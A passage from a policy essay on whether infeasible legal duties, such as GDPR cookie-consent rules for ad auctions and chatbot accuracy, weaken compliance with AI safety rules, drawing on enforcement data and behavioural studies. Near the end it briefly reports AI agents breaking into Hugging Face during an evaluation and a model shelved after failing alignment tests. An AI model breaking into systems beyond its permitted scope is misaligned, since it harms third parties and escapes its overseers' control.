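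Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law*, are slightly more cautious, calling the GDPR's transparency requirements "difficult—and perhaps impossible" for these auctions to meet. One possible solution is to show each visitor's data to only a small group of bidders, perhaps in rotation. Veale and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because it would be hard for visitors to withdraw consent from earlier groups and for the system to keep track of their choices. These objections seem weaker for a site that works with the same ten named partners all year, but such a site would no longer be using the open auction.

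A website can also choose advertisements based on the page's content, without tracking the reader. Nouwens and colleagues mention that this has been financially viable for the Dutch public broadcaster. Whether the duty is infeasible therefore depends on what counts as the regulated activity. An advertising-funded website can comply, though it may earn less. An open advertising auction probably can't comply, so the consent rule works much like a ban on that business, as noyb's strict reading of the accuracy duty does for chatbots.

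The courts have not decided whether these auctions can ever obtain valid consent. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the TC string can be personal data and that IAB Europe can be jointly responsible for how the framework handles people's choices. According to SCL's *Belgian Market Court confirms limited role of IAB Europe in the TCF*, the Court also held that IAB Europe is not responsible under the GDPR for what companies do with the data afterwards, unless someone shows that it influenced the purposes and means of that processing.

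The Belgian Market Court applied this ruling in May 2025. It annulled the Data Protection Authority's 2022 decision on procedural grounds but confirmed the infringements and the fine (Belgian Data Protection Authority, *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case*, 2025). But it rejected the finding that IAB Europe shared responsibility for processing done entirely within the auction system. On 7 January 2026 the same court annulled the authority's approval of IAB Europe's plan to repair the framework and told the authority to reassess the plan more narrowly (PPC Land, *Belgian court hands IAB Europe a major TCF win*). IAB Europe (2026) welcomed the ruling.

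These judgments make the hard duty more difficult to enforce. Veale and colleagues had hoped that the Belgian decision would let authorities deal with the whole system through one organisation. Hogan Lovells' *EU digital advertising* notes that the 2025 ruling did not directly address the exact responsibilities of the other companies involved. An authority that wants to challenge the auctions may now have to build separate cases against bidders, brokers and websites, of which there are hundreds. Weak enforcement and infeasibility are hard to separate here, because the open structure that makes informed consent so difficult also leaves authorities without an obvious defendant.

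### What the measurements found

The duties that are easy to meet provide clearer evidence. In August and September 2024, Nouwens and colleagues tried to visit up to 10,000 of the most popular sites under the national domain of each of 31 European countries. They collected data from 254,148 sites, of which 67% had a consent banner. A banner passed their test if it let users accept or refuse on the first screen with similar prominence for both options, had no optional boxes already ticked, and gave some access to more detailed choices.

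Only 15% of the banners passed. The most common fault was a missing reject button, as 88% of banners had a button for accepting but only 45% had one for refusing. The researchers did not check whether sites respected the visitor's choice, so the true compliance rate is probably lower. It is very hard to blame the missing buttons on infeasibility, since tens of thousands of other sites had them.

An earlier study, *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024), did check what happened after a refusal. It used a crawler to read banners in eleven languages, click on the options and record the cookies set afterwards. The crawler successfully tested 85,443 of 97,090 sites taken from the March 2023 popularity lists of 15 countries. Of the 16,231 sites with a reject option, 65.4% appeared to set analytics or advertising cookies after the crawler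 had refused them. Among all sites with a banner, 73.4% set such cookies before the visitor had chosen anything.

Popular sites were more likely to show a cookie banner. Among the top 1,000 sites in each country, 24% of those using cookies that require consent had no banner, compared with 56% in the least popular group tested. But 70% of the top sites with a reject button ignored a refusal, compared with 57% in the least popular group. Popular sites can presumably afford competent engineers, so lack of technical ability is not a convincing excuse. They may also have more advertising partners, any of which can place a cookie the site did not intend. Bouhoula and colleagues suspect that both ignorance and malice contribute to the violations.

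*Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* (2025) reports the highest failure rate. Its researchers used their tool, ConsentChk, to check 1,793 popular English-language sites, which they visited repeatedly from eight places in October 2024. When visited from Ireland, 96.18% of the sites had at least one violation, meaning that the site used a cookie after a refusal, failed to list it in the consent software, or listed it in two contradictory categories. The researchers warn that these violations do not necessarily break the law.

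A test that fails a site for one bad cookie will fail nearly every site that uses many. If a site has n cookies and each independently has a chance q of misbehaving, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a site sets 30 cookies and each has a 10% chance of breaking the rules, the site has about a 96% chance of at least one violation, even though 90% of cookies comply. Real cookies are not independent, but the example shows how a 96% failure rate can hide large differences between sites. When the sites were visited from the United States, where the rules are looser, the failure rate was only slightly higher, at 97.72%, but the sites set almost 12 more cookies on average than they did for Irish visitors and had about 10 more violations.

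Suppose a site has a balanced banner but sets one unlisted advertising cookie after a refusal. It passes the test by Nouwens and colleagues, who looked only at the banner. It also passes the refusal test by Bouhoula and colleagues, who required at least two suspicious cookies to avoid false accusations. The site would fail ConsentChk if the cookie contained personal information. The choice of evidence also affects the results. A 2020 study examined the choice that each site recorded and found that only 5% of sites using IAB Europe's framework ignored a refusal. Bouhoula and colleagues instead examined the cookies that sites set, and put the figure at 82%.

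These failure rates don't measure whether the law has reduced tracking. To study that, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy*, visited the same 525 globally popular sites from ten countries in January 2025. They loaded each page without touching its banner and counted connections to known advertising, analytics and social-media trackers. The 420 sites that loaded in every country averaged 4.8 connections when visited from Germany and Spain and 9.7 when visited from the eight countries outside the EU. In a test of 36 sites, leaving the banner alone resulted in 48.5% fewer connections than accepting in Germany and 21.1% fewer in California.

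European cookie law has probably done some good despite low compliance rates. Brazil, India and South Korea also require consent before tracking, but visitors there encountered more trackers than visitors in Germany and Spain. Yu and colleagues think enforcement explains much of the difference. They rate it as low in Brazil and India and medium in South Korea. But their data show only a correlation, and global companies may care more about the EU because its market is larger. Some of the remaining connections to trackers may also be lawful.

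### The British campaign

The UK kept both sets of rules after it left the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), came close to testing the two explanations. In January 2025 it announced that it would check the country's 1,000 most-used websites. It looked at whether a site set non-essential advertising cookies before the visitor had a choice, whether refusing them was as easy as accepting them, and whether the site set them without consent.

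The ICO (2025) reported that by December, 979 of the sites had passed their most recent check and 21 were still failing. Of the 979, 415 had passed without any intervention, and the other 564 failed at first but changed after the ICO contacted them. The ICO first sent letters describing each site's faults, then opened investigations where letters did not work. It also issued 17 preliminary enforcement notices, which warn a company of formal action.

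Of the 585 sites that had not passed the checks unprompted, 96% later complied, and the regulator had to issue a preliminary notice to fewer than 3% of them. If the duties had been infeasible, sites under pressure would have improved their paperwork but continued tracking. Two of the three checks concerned the cookies themselves, so a site could not pass just by redesigning its banner. For these duties, weak enforcement is clearly the better explanation.

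The campaign resembles what Kleiman proposed for an authority with limited resources. The ICO chose a fixed group, announced what it would check and made follow-up almost certain. It did not need an enormous fine. The maximum penalty for breaching the UK's cookie regulations was £500,000 at the time, although the ICO could seek much more under the UK GDPR.

The figures come from the ICO, which designed the test and had promised results by the end of the year. It reported no comparison with similar sites that it had left alone, and some of the 415 may have fixed their banners after hearing about the campaign. Sites that passed could also revert to their old practices, a risk the ICO acknowledges and says it will monitor. Companies can also replace cookies with forms of tracking that a cookie test may miss, such as requiring visitors to log in.

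The campaign also did not address the hard duty, which is to ensure that consent is informed. When a visitor to one of the 979 sites clicks "accept", the site may still send their data to a large real-time bidding auction, and the regulator did not test whether the visitor understood that. The result supports enforcing simple duties on large sites, but it does not show that inspectors could make consent to real-time bidding valid.

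### Why fines seemed to make no difference

The British result seems hard to reconcile with Nouwens and colleagues' statistics. Across the 31 countries they studied, official guidance was associated with only 2.8 percentage points more compliance, and a history of fines had no detectable effect. Guidance explained 0.8% of the variation in compliance, while the supplier of a site's consent software explained about 18%.

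But their measure of fines was crude. It recorded only whether a country's authorities had ever fined anyone over cookies, not how recent, large or well publicised the fine was. Public lists of fines are also incomplete, and the researchers warn that the result does not prove fines are ineffective. Authorities may be more likely to impose fines where compliance is poor, which would hide any benefit. Compliance did not consistently rise with guidance and fines across countries. It was 25% in Slovakia, which had neither on record, and 9% in the Netherlands, which had both.

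France is the best place to look for an effect of enforcement, because its authority, the CNIL, has fined several large companies over cookies. In France 63% of banners had a reject button, the second-highest share in Europe after Denmark's 72%, and 23% passed the full test, both well above average. But the CNIL had also issued detailed guidance, and many French sites use tarteaucitron, a local consent tool with a compliance rate of 54%. A comparison between countries cannot separate the effect of the fines from the effects of the guidance and the tool.

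At the end of 2021, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million because visitors could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse. It gave the company three months to change this in France, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. In April 2022 Google announced a "reject all" button, first in France and then in the rest of Europe. The order very probably caused this change, which fixed the fault the CNIL had named. But Google's other practices still drew penalties, and in September 2025 the CNIL fined it €325 million over advertisements in Gmail and cookies placed when people created accounts.

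Google's button also shows that comparing countries can miss the effect of a fine. If a French fine leads a company to change its product across Europe, compliance also rises in countries that fined nobody, so the gap between them and France does not grow. The share of banners with a reject button rose from under 10% in most 2020 studies to 45% in 2024, although the studies used different samples. French enforcement may have contributed to that rise without making compliance visibly higher in France than elsewhere.

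A fine for Google may still influence the owner of a small website less than a letter about the owner's own site. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reject button would cost a site €30,000 a year in advertising, that the fine for leaving it out is €200,000, and that the authority fines five of 10,000 sites a year. The expected fine is €100 a year, so the owner does nothing. Then the authority writes to say that it has tested the site, found a breach and will test again. If the owner now puts the chance of a fine that year at 50%, the expected fine is €100,000 and the button is worth adding.

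Better defaults in consent-banner software could also reach sites that will never receive a letter. Software suppliers provided at least 67% of the banners in the 2024 data, and three of them, Usercentrics, CookieYes and OneTrust, accounted for a quarter of all banners. Compliance was 17% among Usercentrics banners, 8% among CookieYes banners and 41% among OneTrust banners. If every banner from these three had complied, overall compliance would have risen from 15% to about 35%. The actual gain would be smaller because some customers would override a better default to collect more consents.

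The 18% figure probably overstates the suppliers' influence on compliance. A site that wants to comply may choose stricter software, in which case the software did not cause the compliance. The statistical model also appears to include all 270,369 sites the researchers tried to visit, not only the 169,901 with banners. If so, part of the apparent influence is the difference between having a supplier's banner and having no banner.

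The ICO took the same approach during its campaign. It talked to the suppliers that serve nearly 80% of the UK's top 500 sites, and they made significant changes so that their banners would comply by default. Countries with a history of occasional fines differed little from other countries in 2024, while systematic checks combined with better defaults changed nearly all of the largest British sites in 2025. These findings are compatible because Nouwens and colleagues collected their data before the suppliers made their changes and before most of the letters.

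### Enforcement across the GDPR

Most companies covered by the GDPR have never experienced anything like the British campaign. The law firm DLA Piper counted about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines between May 2018 and January 2026, but Ireland's regulator, the lead authority for many large technology companies, imposed more than €4 billion of that. The total also included Luxembourg's fine against Amazon, which has since been annulled. Spain's authority has issued the most fines, but most of them were small.

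Yu and colleagues cite 833 fines for processing data without a sufficient legal basis, the category that includes missing consent. These fines totaled about €3.01 billion by March 2026. The average was €3.6 million, but a few very large fines make up much of the total. Each of the 30 countries issued an average of three to four such fines per year over almost eight years, and many had nothing to do with websites.

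Complaints seldom end in a fine. noyb calculated from official figures that about 1.3% of the cases before EU authorities between 2018 and 2023 did. The rate for guilty companies would be higher, because some complaints are unfounded. Authorities can also settle a case or order changes instead of issuing a fine. noyb campaigns for stricter enforcement, so it has a reason to choose a measure that makes authorities look lax. But even if only one case in five had involved a serious breach, and all the fines were for serious breaches, fewer than 7% of those breaches would have led to a fine.

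In January 2024 noyb published a survey of more than 1,000 data-protection professionals. About 74% thought that an authority would find relevant violations if it inspected an average company. The sample was not representative. Campaigners recruited the respondents, and people with low opinions of their employers may have been more likely to answer. But the respondents manage compliance for companies, and they seem to have little reason to invent a problem that reflects badly on their own profession.

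The answers do not show whether the violations respondents expected were of feasible duties. An inspector might find that a firm had left out a reject button, which is easy to provide, or that it could not trace every copy of someone's data, which may be impossible. About two thirds of respondents said that a fine against their own company would push its management towards compliance, and roughly six in ten said the same of fines against other companies. The cookie data do not justify that much optimism about fines against other companies, though cookies are only a small part of these professionals' work.

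### Changing the rules

The European Commission proposed new cookie rules in November 2025, in a bill separate from the AI amendment that became law the following July. The bill would move the rules on personal data collected through cookies from the ePrivacy Directive into the GDPR. Websites would not need consent to measure their own audience or keep their services secure. They would have to let visitors refuse with a single click, and could not ask again for the same purpose for six months. None of this takes effect until the European Parliament and the member states' governments approve a text.

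The single-click rule for refusing cookies mostly restates a duty that authorities already find in the law. Stating it explicitly would still help, because companies could no longer argue about whether a reject button belongs on the first screen, and authorities could check thousands of sites automatically. The exemption for audience measurement would make some current breaches lawful. Compliance rates could then rise without any fall in tracking, so a before-and-after study will need to measure compliance and tracking separately.

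The proposal would also let people set their preferences once in a browser, which would send those preferences to every site they visit. Websites would have to obey the signal after a transition period, except those run by media companies, which the Commission wanted to protect from losing advertising income. This exception would cover many of the news sites where readers see the longest lists of advertising partners.

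A browser signal could make refusal much easier to express and enforce. It would do less for people who accept, because they still could not know which of several hundred companies would receive their data or what those companies would add to it. The ICO is also exploring with the British government a change that might allow some low-risk advertising without consent. That could give websites a feasible alternative to the auctions, but whether they used it would depend on how much it paid and whether anyone enforced the rules against the auctions.

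## Does failure on one rule weaken compliance with safety rules?

Critics fear that companies will neglect rules against serious dangers once they are used to breaking rules they may be unable to meet, such as those on advertising consent and chatbot accuracy.

This kind of spillover could happen in three ways. A company may see breaches go unpunished and conclude that the regulator is weak. People may lose respect for law in general after dealing with one that seems absurd. Or staff who breach a rule every day may get used to it and stop treating breaches as a problem. The difference matters because a developer that has learned that Ireland's data-protection authority is slow has no reason to ignore California's attorney general, but a developer whose staff have lost respect for law might ignore both.

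### Learning that the regulator is weak

The best evidence that companies learn from how a regulator treats others comes from American paper mills. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) covers 217 large mills between 1988 and 1996. Each mill's permit limited two kinds of water pollution, and the mill reported its discharges every month. The mills broke their limits 423 times, but regulators imposed only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

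In the year after a mill was fined, the statewide violation rate fell by about two thirds. The other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. In the second year, the effect on other mills shrank to about 27%. Formal warnings and orders that cost the mill no money had no detectable effect.

Some of that improvement might have happened anyway if states tend to issue fines after an unusually bad spell. But bad spells at a mill faded within about three months, and the average fine came more than five months after the violation. Mills might also have responded to a fine by hiding their pollution. Shimshack and Ward compared reports from months with and without an inspector on site and found no sign of this, although a mill could have polluted less during the visit.

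If firms can learn from another firm's fine that a regulator is serious, they can presumably learn the opposite from a run of unpunished breaches. Suppose a firm thinks its regulator is equally likely to be tough, punishing 30% of breaches, or weak, punishing 3%, and so puts the chance of punishment at 16.5%. The firm then sees ten breaches at other companies go unpunished. That would happen 74% of the time with a weak regulator but only 3% of the time with a tough one, so the firm's estimate falls to 4%. If the regulator then fines somebody, the estimate rises to 10.5%.

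These invented figures assume that a tough regulator would have punished those breaches. If everyone knows the duty is infeasible, a tough regulator might also leave them unpunished, and the firm then learns nothing about how the regulator would treat a breach of a safety rule. But a sensible regulator can look weak if it doesn't explain why it hasn't acted. No authority has explained whether the accuracy duty is the reason the two noyb complaints against OpenAI remain unresolved.

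The paper-mill study covers one set of pollution limits and assumes that a mill responds only to enforcement in its own jurisdiction, so it cannot show that neglect of one rule weakens compliance with another. *When and Why do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) comes closer. It found that, among 116 pulp and paper mills between 1979 and 1990, those that had violated water-pollution or workplace-safety rules also complied less often with air-pollution rules. A different federal agency enforces workplace safety, so the mills had not simply learned that one regulator was lax.

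However, a badly run mill may break all three sets of rules without one breach causing another. The characteristics of the parent company mostly made no significant difference, which suggests that the cause lay in the individual mill. Similarly, if the AI developers with the worst privacy records also had the worst safety records, poor management could explain both.

### Losing respect for law

The idea that one bad law discredits the rest is much older than the evidence for it. People said it about Prohibition in the United States and later about laws against marijuana. Nadler found no experiment that had tested the idea, so she ran three and reported them in *Flouting the Law* (2005).

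In the first, 98 students read six newspaper stories, supposedly to judge the quality of the writing. Three of the stories were about laws on property seizure, income tax and landlords' searches of tenants' homes. One group read versions that made the laws seem fair, and the other read versions that made them seem unjust. A different researcher then asked the students, in what looked like a separate study, how likely they were to commit eight common offences, such as speeding, parking illegally and copying software.

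Students who had read stories about unjust laws said they were more likely to break other laws. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations, so a random student from that group would give more lawless answers than a random student from the other group about 61% of the time. The gap was clearest for copying software, and there was none for tax. But the students were only predicting their own behaviour, minutes after reading the stories.

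The other two experiments measured a decision. Participants learned about a real case in which a young man walked away while his friend attacked a girl, and the friend then murdered her. Some read that the man who walked away went to prison for a year, and others that he went unpunished. All then acted as jurors in the trial of a homeless man who had clearly stolen a shopping cart and would get life imprisonment under a "three strikes" law if convicted. The judge's instructions required a guilty verdict, so a juror who voted to acquit was disobeying the law.

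Among 228 students, the first case made no overall difference to acquittals. The acquittal rate was 43% among those who had read about the unpunished man and 41% among the others. Women responded as Nadler had predicted, but men did the opposite. When she repeated the experiment online with 149 adults, the rate was 39% after the unjust outcome, 16% after the just one and 24% among people who had read neither. The difference between the first two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the third. So the unjust outcome may have made people more willing to disobey, or the just outcome may have made them less willing.

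A juror who acquits a man to spare him life in prison also has a different motive from a company that skips a safety test to save money. *Moral spillovers* (Mullen and Nadler, 2008) tested for small acts of selfishness instead. Students read about a doctor on trial for an illegal late-term abortion and later had to return a borrowed pen, which the researchers had secretly numbered. When the doctor was convicted, 25% of students with strong pro-choice moral convictions kept the pen, compared with 4% of those without such convictions. When the doctor was acquitted, 0% of the first group and 15% of the second kept it.

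The published statistics imply that those percentages represent 3 of 12 students who kept a pen in the first group and 1 of 28 in the second, and that only 11 pens went missing in the whole experiment. In a second study, 106 adults tossed a coin unobserved and could earn extra money if they reported tails. People who had just written about someone else's immoral act reported tails 76% of the time, compared with 60.5% for those who had written about an ordinary Tuesday. Only the first figure was significantly above 50%, but with groups this small, the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

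In the pen study, students with no moral stake in the verdict were, if anything, less likely to keep the pen after a conviction than after an acquittal, even though they thought the conviction less fair. A compliance officer may find an infeasible accuracy rule irritating or badly drafted without seeing it as a moral outrage. If so, these experiments give little reason to expect weaker compliance with other rules.

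Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008) found larger effects on the streets of Groningen, in the Netherlands, in *The Spreading of Disorder*. They arranged for passers-by to see or hear that others had broken one rule, then watched whether the passers-by broke a different one.

| What people saw or heard | What they then did | Without the violation | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti beside a sign forbidding it | Dropped a flyer left on their bicycle | 33% | 69% |
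| Bicycles locked to a fence against police orders | Took a forbidden short cut through the fence | 27% | 82% |
| Shopping carts left in a car park | Dropped a flyer left on their car | 30% | 58% |
| Illegal firecrackers | Dropped a flyer left on their bicycle | 52% | 80% |
| Graffiti on a mailbox | Stole an envelope containing €5 | 13% | 27% |
| Litter around a mailbox | Stole an envelope containing €5 | 13% | 25% |

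Keizer and colleagues think that seeing one broken rule weakens people's wish to behave properly, and that people then act out of convenience or greed. They do not think people were simply concluding that they would get away with it. The local police generally tolerated litter but not theft, so a potential thief should have learned little about the risk from seeing litter on the ground.

Researchers in several European countries replicated the Groningen results, but the two largest follow-ups gave them weaker support. Volker (2017) ran 84 field experiments with 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods and found a smaller effect than the original study. Lanfear (2017), in *Disorder in the Neighborhood*, left letters with a visible $5 bill near mailboxes in six Seattle neighbourhoods and recorded what happened in 2,786 cases. Graffiti and litter made people less likely to post the letter for its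 owner, but no more likely to steal it. Disorder may therefore discourage voluntary help more than it encourages theft, which would matter for safety work that no law requires.

The effect also seems to depend on the stakes. In later experiments, when the envelope held €100 instead of €5, some people still took it, but litter no longer affected whether they did. A developer deciding whether to release a model worth billions is probably in a similar position, because the other reasons for and against release are much stronger than the state of the company's privacy paperwork.

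Seeing others break one norm has more effect on norms that people regard as similar, according to *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, a working paper based on laboratory and field experiments. Workers who learned that celebrities had evaded taxes stole more at work, presumably because both acts involve taking money that belongs to others. A false date of birth and a missing test for bioweapons risk have much less in common. But the laboratory experiments also found spillover between fairly dissimilar norms when people had first had the chance to break the original norm themselves. That is closer to a developer's situation than only seeing others break a rule, since the developer is itself in breach.

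### Getting used to breach

Workers who break a rule regularly may come to see the breach as normal, as has long happened on railways. The psychologist James Reason pointed out that railways tend to add a new prohibition after each accident, until the permitted ways of working are too few to get the job done. Shunters, who couple and uncouple wagons, were forbidden to stand between moving wagons, but some did so because it made coupling easier, and some died. For *Not Working to Rule* (1998), Rebecca Lawton asked British shunters why they and their colleagues broke rules. They mentioned speed, time pressure and inexperience more often than rules that were impossible to work to. Infeasibility was one cause of routine violations, but apparently not the main one.

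*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the best-known account of how an organisation gets used to danger. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They analysed the damage, decided that the ring still had a margin of safety and a second ring behind it, and accepted the risk. More damage followed on later flights, and each safe return gave the engineers another reason to regard erosion as normal. In January 1986 managers overruled engineers who advised against launching Challenger in unusually cold weather. A joint failed and seven astronauts died.

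Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She thought NASA's managers had mostly followed the agency's procedures, documenting the damage and getting approval for each flight, even as the safety standard those procedures were meant to protect weakened. Her account differed from the common belief that the managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to their schedule.

NASA also came to tolerate foam breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank. The specifications did not allow it, but it happened so often that the agency came to treat it as a maintenance problem, until a piece fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Two accidents are too few to show whether tolerating one hazard made NASA more tolerant of others, or whether the same pressures, such as a tight budget and a demanding schedule, led to the same mistake twice.

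The US Army study comes closer to showing spillover between rules, since officers who falsified records of impossible training also invented dates for counselling sessions they could have held. The same might happen at an AI company if the same people handled both kinds of duty. An engineer who has spent two years recording a model's false statements as a "known limitation" could start recording failed safety tests that way too. At a large developer, though, lawyers and privacy staff usually deal with complaints about accuracy, while separate teams test for dangerous capabilities. The habit would have to spread from one group to the other, perhaps through executives who supervise both.

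### Who reports a breach when everyone is in breach?

Widespread violation can also weaken enforcement by discouraging people from reporting it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson modelled this in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2017). In their model, people choose how much to engage in a harmful behaviour, such as tax evasion, and then meet a random partner. Everyone prefers a partner who behaves much as they do and suffers from a partner's harmful behaviour.

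The law limits the behaviour. The authorities catch some offenders themselves but depend on offenders' partners to report others. A law-abiding partner gains from reporting, because an offender who is caught must pay a fine and return to the legal limit. A partner who is also breaking the law keeps quiet, since an investigation would expose both. An offender is therefore more likely to be caught when more people obey the law.

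Acemoglu and Jackson conclude that tightening a legal limit can reduce harmful behaviour among people who obey it and increase it among those who do not. Some people decide that the new limit is too demanding and stop obeying, which leaves fewer people willing to report violations and makes it safer to break the law. Someone who has already decided to break it also has little reason to stay close to the limit.

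A simplified example with invented numbers shows how quickly reporting can collapse. Each firm works with one randomly chosen partner, and the fine for a breach is €1 million. Inspectors find 10% of breaches on their own. A law-abiding partner reports every breach, so if a share s of firms obeys, the chance of getting caught is

0.1 + 0.9s

At first, the cost of obeying varies evenly across firms from nothing to €1 million. Every firm obeys, because a breach is certain to be discovered and obeying never costs more than the fine. A stricter law then doubles every firm's cost, raising the top of the range to €2 million.

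If every breach were still detected, half the firms would obey. But with only half obeying, the chance of detection falls to 55%, and obeying is worthwhile only for the 27.5% of firms whose costs are below €550,000. With fewer firms obeying, the chance falls to about 35%, more firms stop obeying, and the process continues until only 9% obey and a breach has an 18% chance of being detected. The higher cost alone halves the number of firms that obey, and the loss of reports then reduces the remaining number by about four fifths.

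With an infeasible duty, nobody obeys and the chance of detection falls to the 10% that inspectors achieve alone. That may not matter much if the duty was pointless. The greater danger is to other rules, which the model does not cover. Suppose a developer learns that a business partner has concealed a serious safety incident. Because everyone breaches an infeasible accuracy duty, an investigation might also reveal the developer's own breaches, which gives it a reason to say nothing even if its own safety record is excellent.

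But AI safety laws rely mainly on employees to report problems, and employees are in a different position from the partners in Acemoglu and Jackson's model. An engineer does not have to pay the company's GDPR fine and can usually report a safety problem without admitting to anything. California's SB 53 bars retaliation against staff who work on serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the EU, the AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, and the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

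That is less true of someone who has signed a misleading report or helped to prepare one. In a company where false certification is routine, the people who know most about a breach may also be the most exposed by an investigation. Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to stay quiet. And if Lanfear's result applies inside companies, people may be less willing to take on the risky, unrewarded job of reporting where others openly ignore rules. A law against retaliation doesn't help with any of these problems unless it also covers the reporter's own part in the breach.

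### Does spillover reach AI safety?

No published study appears to have tested whether breaching one AI rule changes a company's compliance with another. The argument that it does therefore relies on comparisons with paper mills, students and passers-by, and on a few recent events.

Failure on one rule could plausibly weaken compliance with others. At many companies, privacy officers have taken on AI governance, so the people who handle the GDPR's accuracy duty may also interpret the AI Act, with the same budget and the same relationship with senior management. If they warn of a huge fine for inaccurate output and nothing happens for years, executives may discount their next warning, even if it concerns a different law. Politicians and journalists also talk about "AI rules" as if they were a single thing, so an executive who reads only the headlines may take a delay to one rule as a retreat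 on all of them.

However, different bodies enforce the rules. Ireland's data-protection authority handles OpenAI's accuracy complaints, the EU's AI Office supervises its general-purpose models, and California's attorney general enforces SB 53. A developer's lawyers can surely tell these enforcers apart. They can also see that SB 53's duties are feasible, so experience with an infeasible duty is a poor guide to how a court would treat a breach of SB 53.

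Companies have little evidence so far of how strictly regulators will enforce the safety laws. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold. The European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models only since August and does not appear to have announced a fine. A developer might reasonably doubt that either law has much force, but that doubt would come from the laws' short records and California's low maximum penalty, not from the GDPR.

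In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. California sued OpenAI about four months later, on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times. By contrast, the complaint about Max Schrems's date of birth has been pending since April 2024. Other developers now have reason to take California more seriously, whatever they think of enforcement in Ireland. But the paper mills responded to fines and not to formal warnings, so the effect may depend on whether the state wins and how much OpenAI has to pay.

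If California's allegations are true, OpenAI was careless about a serious risk while it was also failing to meet the GDPR's accuracy duty. Spillover could explain this, but so could commercial pressure or an honest misjudgment of the agents' abilities. Nothing in the public record connects the attack to the company's experience with data protection.

OpenAI's next major decision suggests that years of unresolved accuracy complaints had not led it to ignore every standard it failed to meet. In September 2026, it shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI shelved the release even though competitors were close behind and no regulator is known to have ordered it to.

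This is only one decision, and OpenAI had strong reasons to be careful two months after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also set the standard and ran the tests, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding either was. The delay was short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Still, the episode shows that a developer can have reasons to care about safety that do not depend on its respect for regulators. A deceptive model can embarrass its maker, drive away customers and lead to lawsuits, while a model that gets someone's birthday wrong rarely has those effects.

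The British cookie campaign offers better evidence, although it concerns websites. Once the ICO contacted them, 96% of the sites that had been failing the checks fixed their cookies and banners. Many of the campaign's 1,000 sites presumably sold advertising through open auctions, for which they probably could not obtain valid consent. If an unmet duty badly damaged a company's willingness to obey related rules, those sites should have resisted the regulator's simpler demands. The hard duty and the easy ones came from the same laws, with the same regulator and often the same staff, so noncompliance should have spread more easily between them than from a privacy rule to a safety rule. The unmet duty may still have contributed to the poor compliance before the campaign, but if so, a credible threat of enforcement was enough to overcome it.

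Researchers could look for spillover in AI more directly by checking whether developers' safety reports became later or less complete after a privacy complaint against them stalled. They would need to allow for poor management, which could lead to both the complaint and the weaker reports, and a company that reports more incidents may be more honest rather than less safe. The small number of companies would be a harder problem. Shimshack and Ward's study covered 217 mills and almost 33,000 monthly observations, while only a handful of developers are large enough for most of SB 53's duties to apply, so even a substantial effect might be impossible to distinguish from chance.

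## Can a duty that nobody can yet meet still do good?

An infeasible duty may be worth having despite the harm it does to enforcement. It can force companies to invent things they otherwise would not have, and industries have often met a rule shortly after calling it impossible. It can also keep a product off the market until it is fit to sell, which is how noyb reads the GDPR's accuracy duty.

The case for forcing invention starts with the fact that only the buyer pays for a cleaner car, while everyone in the city breathes the cleaner air. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* describes how Phil Myers, president of the American automotive engineers' society, argued in 1970 that government had to shape the market because individuals would not choose to spend more on cleaner cars. Chatbots have a similar problem, because the person a chatbot defames is usually not the customer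 who pays for it.

A rule that requires only what companies can already do also lets them control how quickly requirements tighten, since a method cannot become mandatory until someone develops it. A technology-forcing rule deliberately requires more than current technology allows. The United States has imposed such rules on cars, chemicals, trains and fuel, with very different results.

### Four deadlines

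The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90% by 1975, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by 1976. No technology at the time could meet these standards, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016). General Motors warned that having to fit catalytic converters to all its 1975 models might halt production. The EPA could suspend the limits for one year, but only for a manufacturer that had tried in good faith and could show the technology was not available.

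The agency refused a suspension in 1972. A federal court told it to reconsider, and in 1973 the agency granted a one-year suspension but set interim limits, which were strictest in California. Carmakers then fitted catalytic converters to most of their 1975 models. This episode, which Gerard and Lave (2005) study in *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, was a success, but it fell well short of the original schedule and limits. After further postponements, the full limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide took effect only in 1980 and 1981, and Congress relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides.

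A California Air Resources Board report cites analyses of several decades of car prices that could not detect any effect of emissions or safety rules, and it finds only a minor effect on total sales. The controls may still have raised prices, since many other things also affected the price of a car over those decades. But the benefit was very large. Today's cars are 99% cleaner than those of 1970, according to Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026), although later, stricter limits account for part of that.

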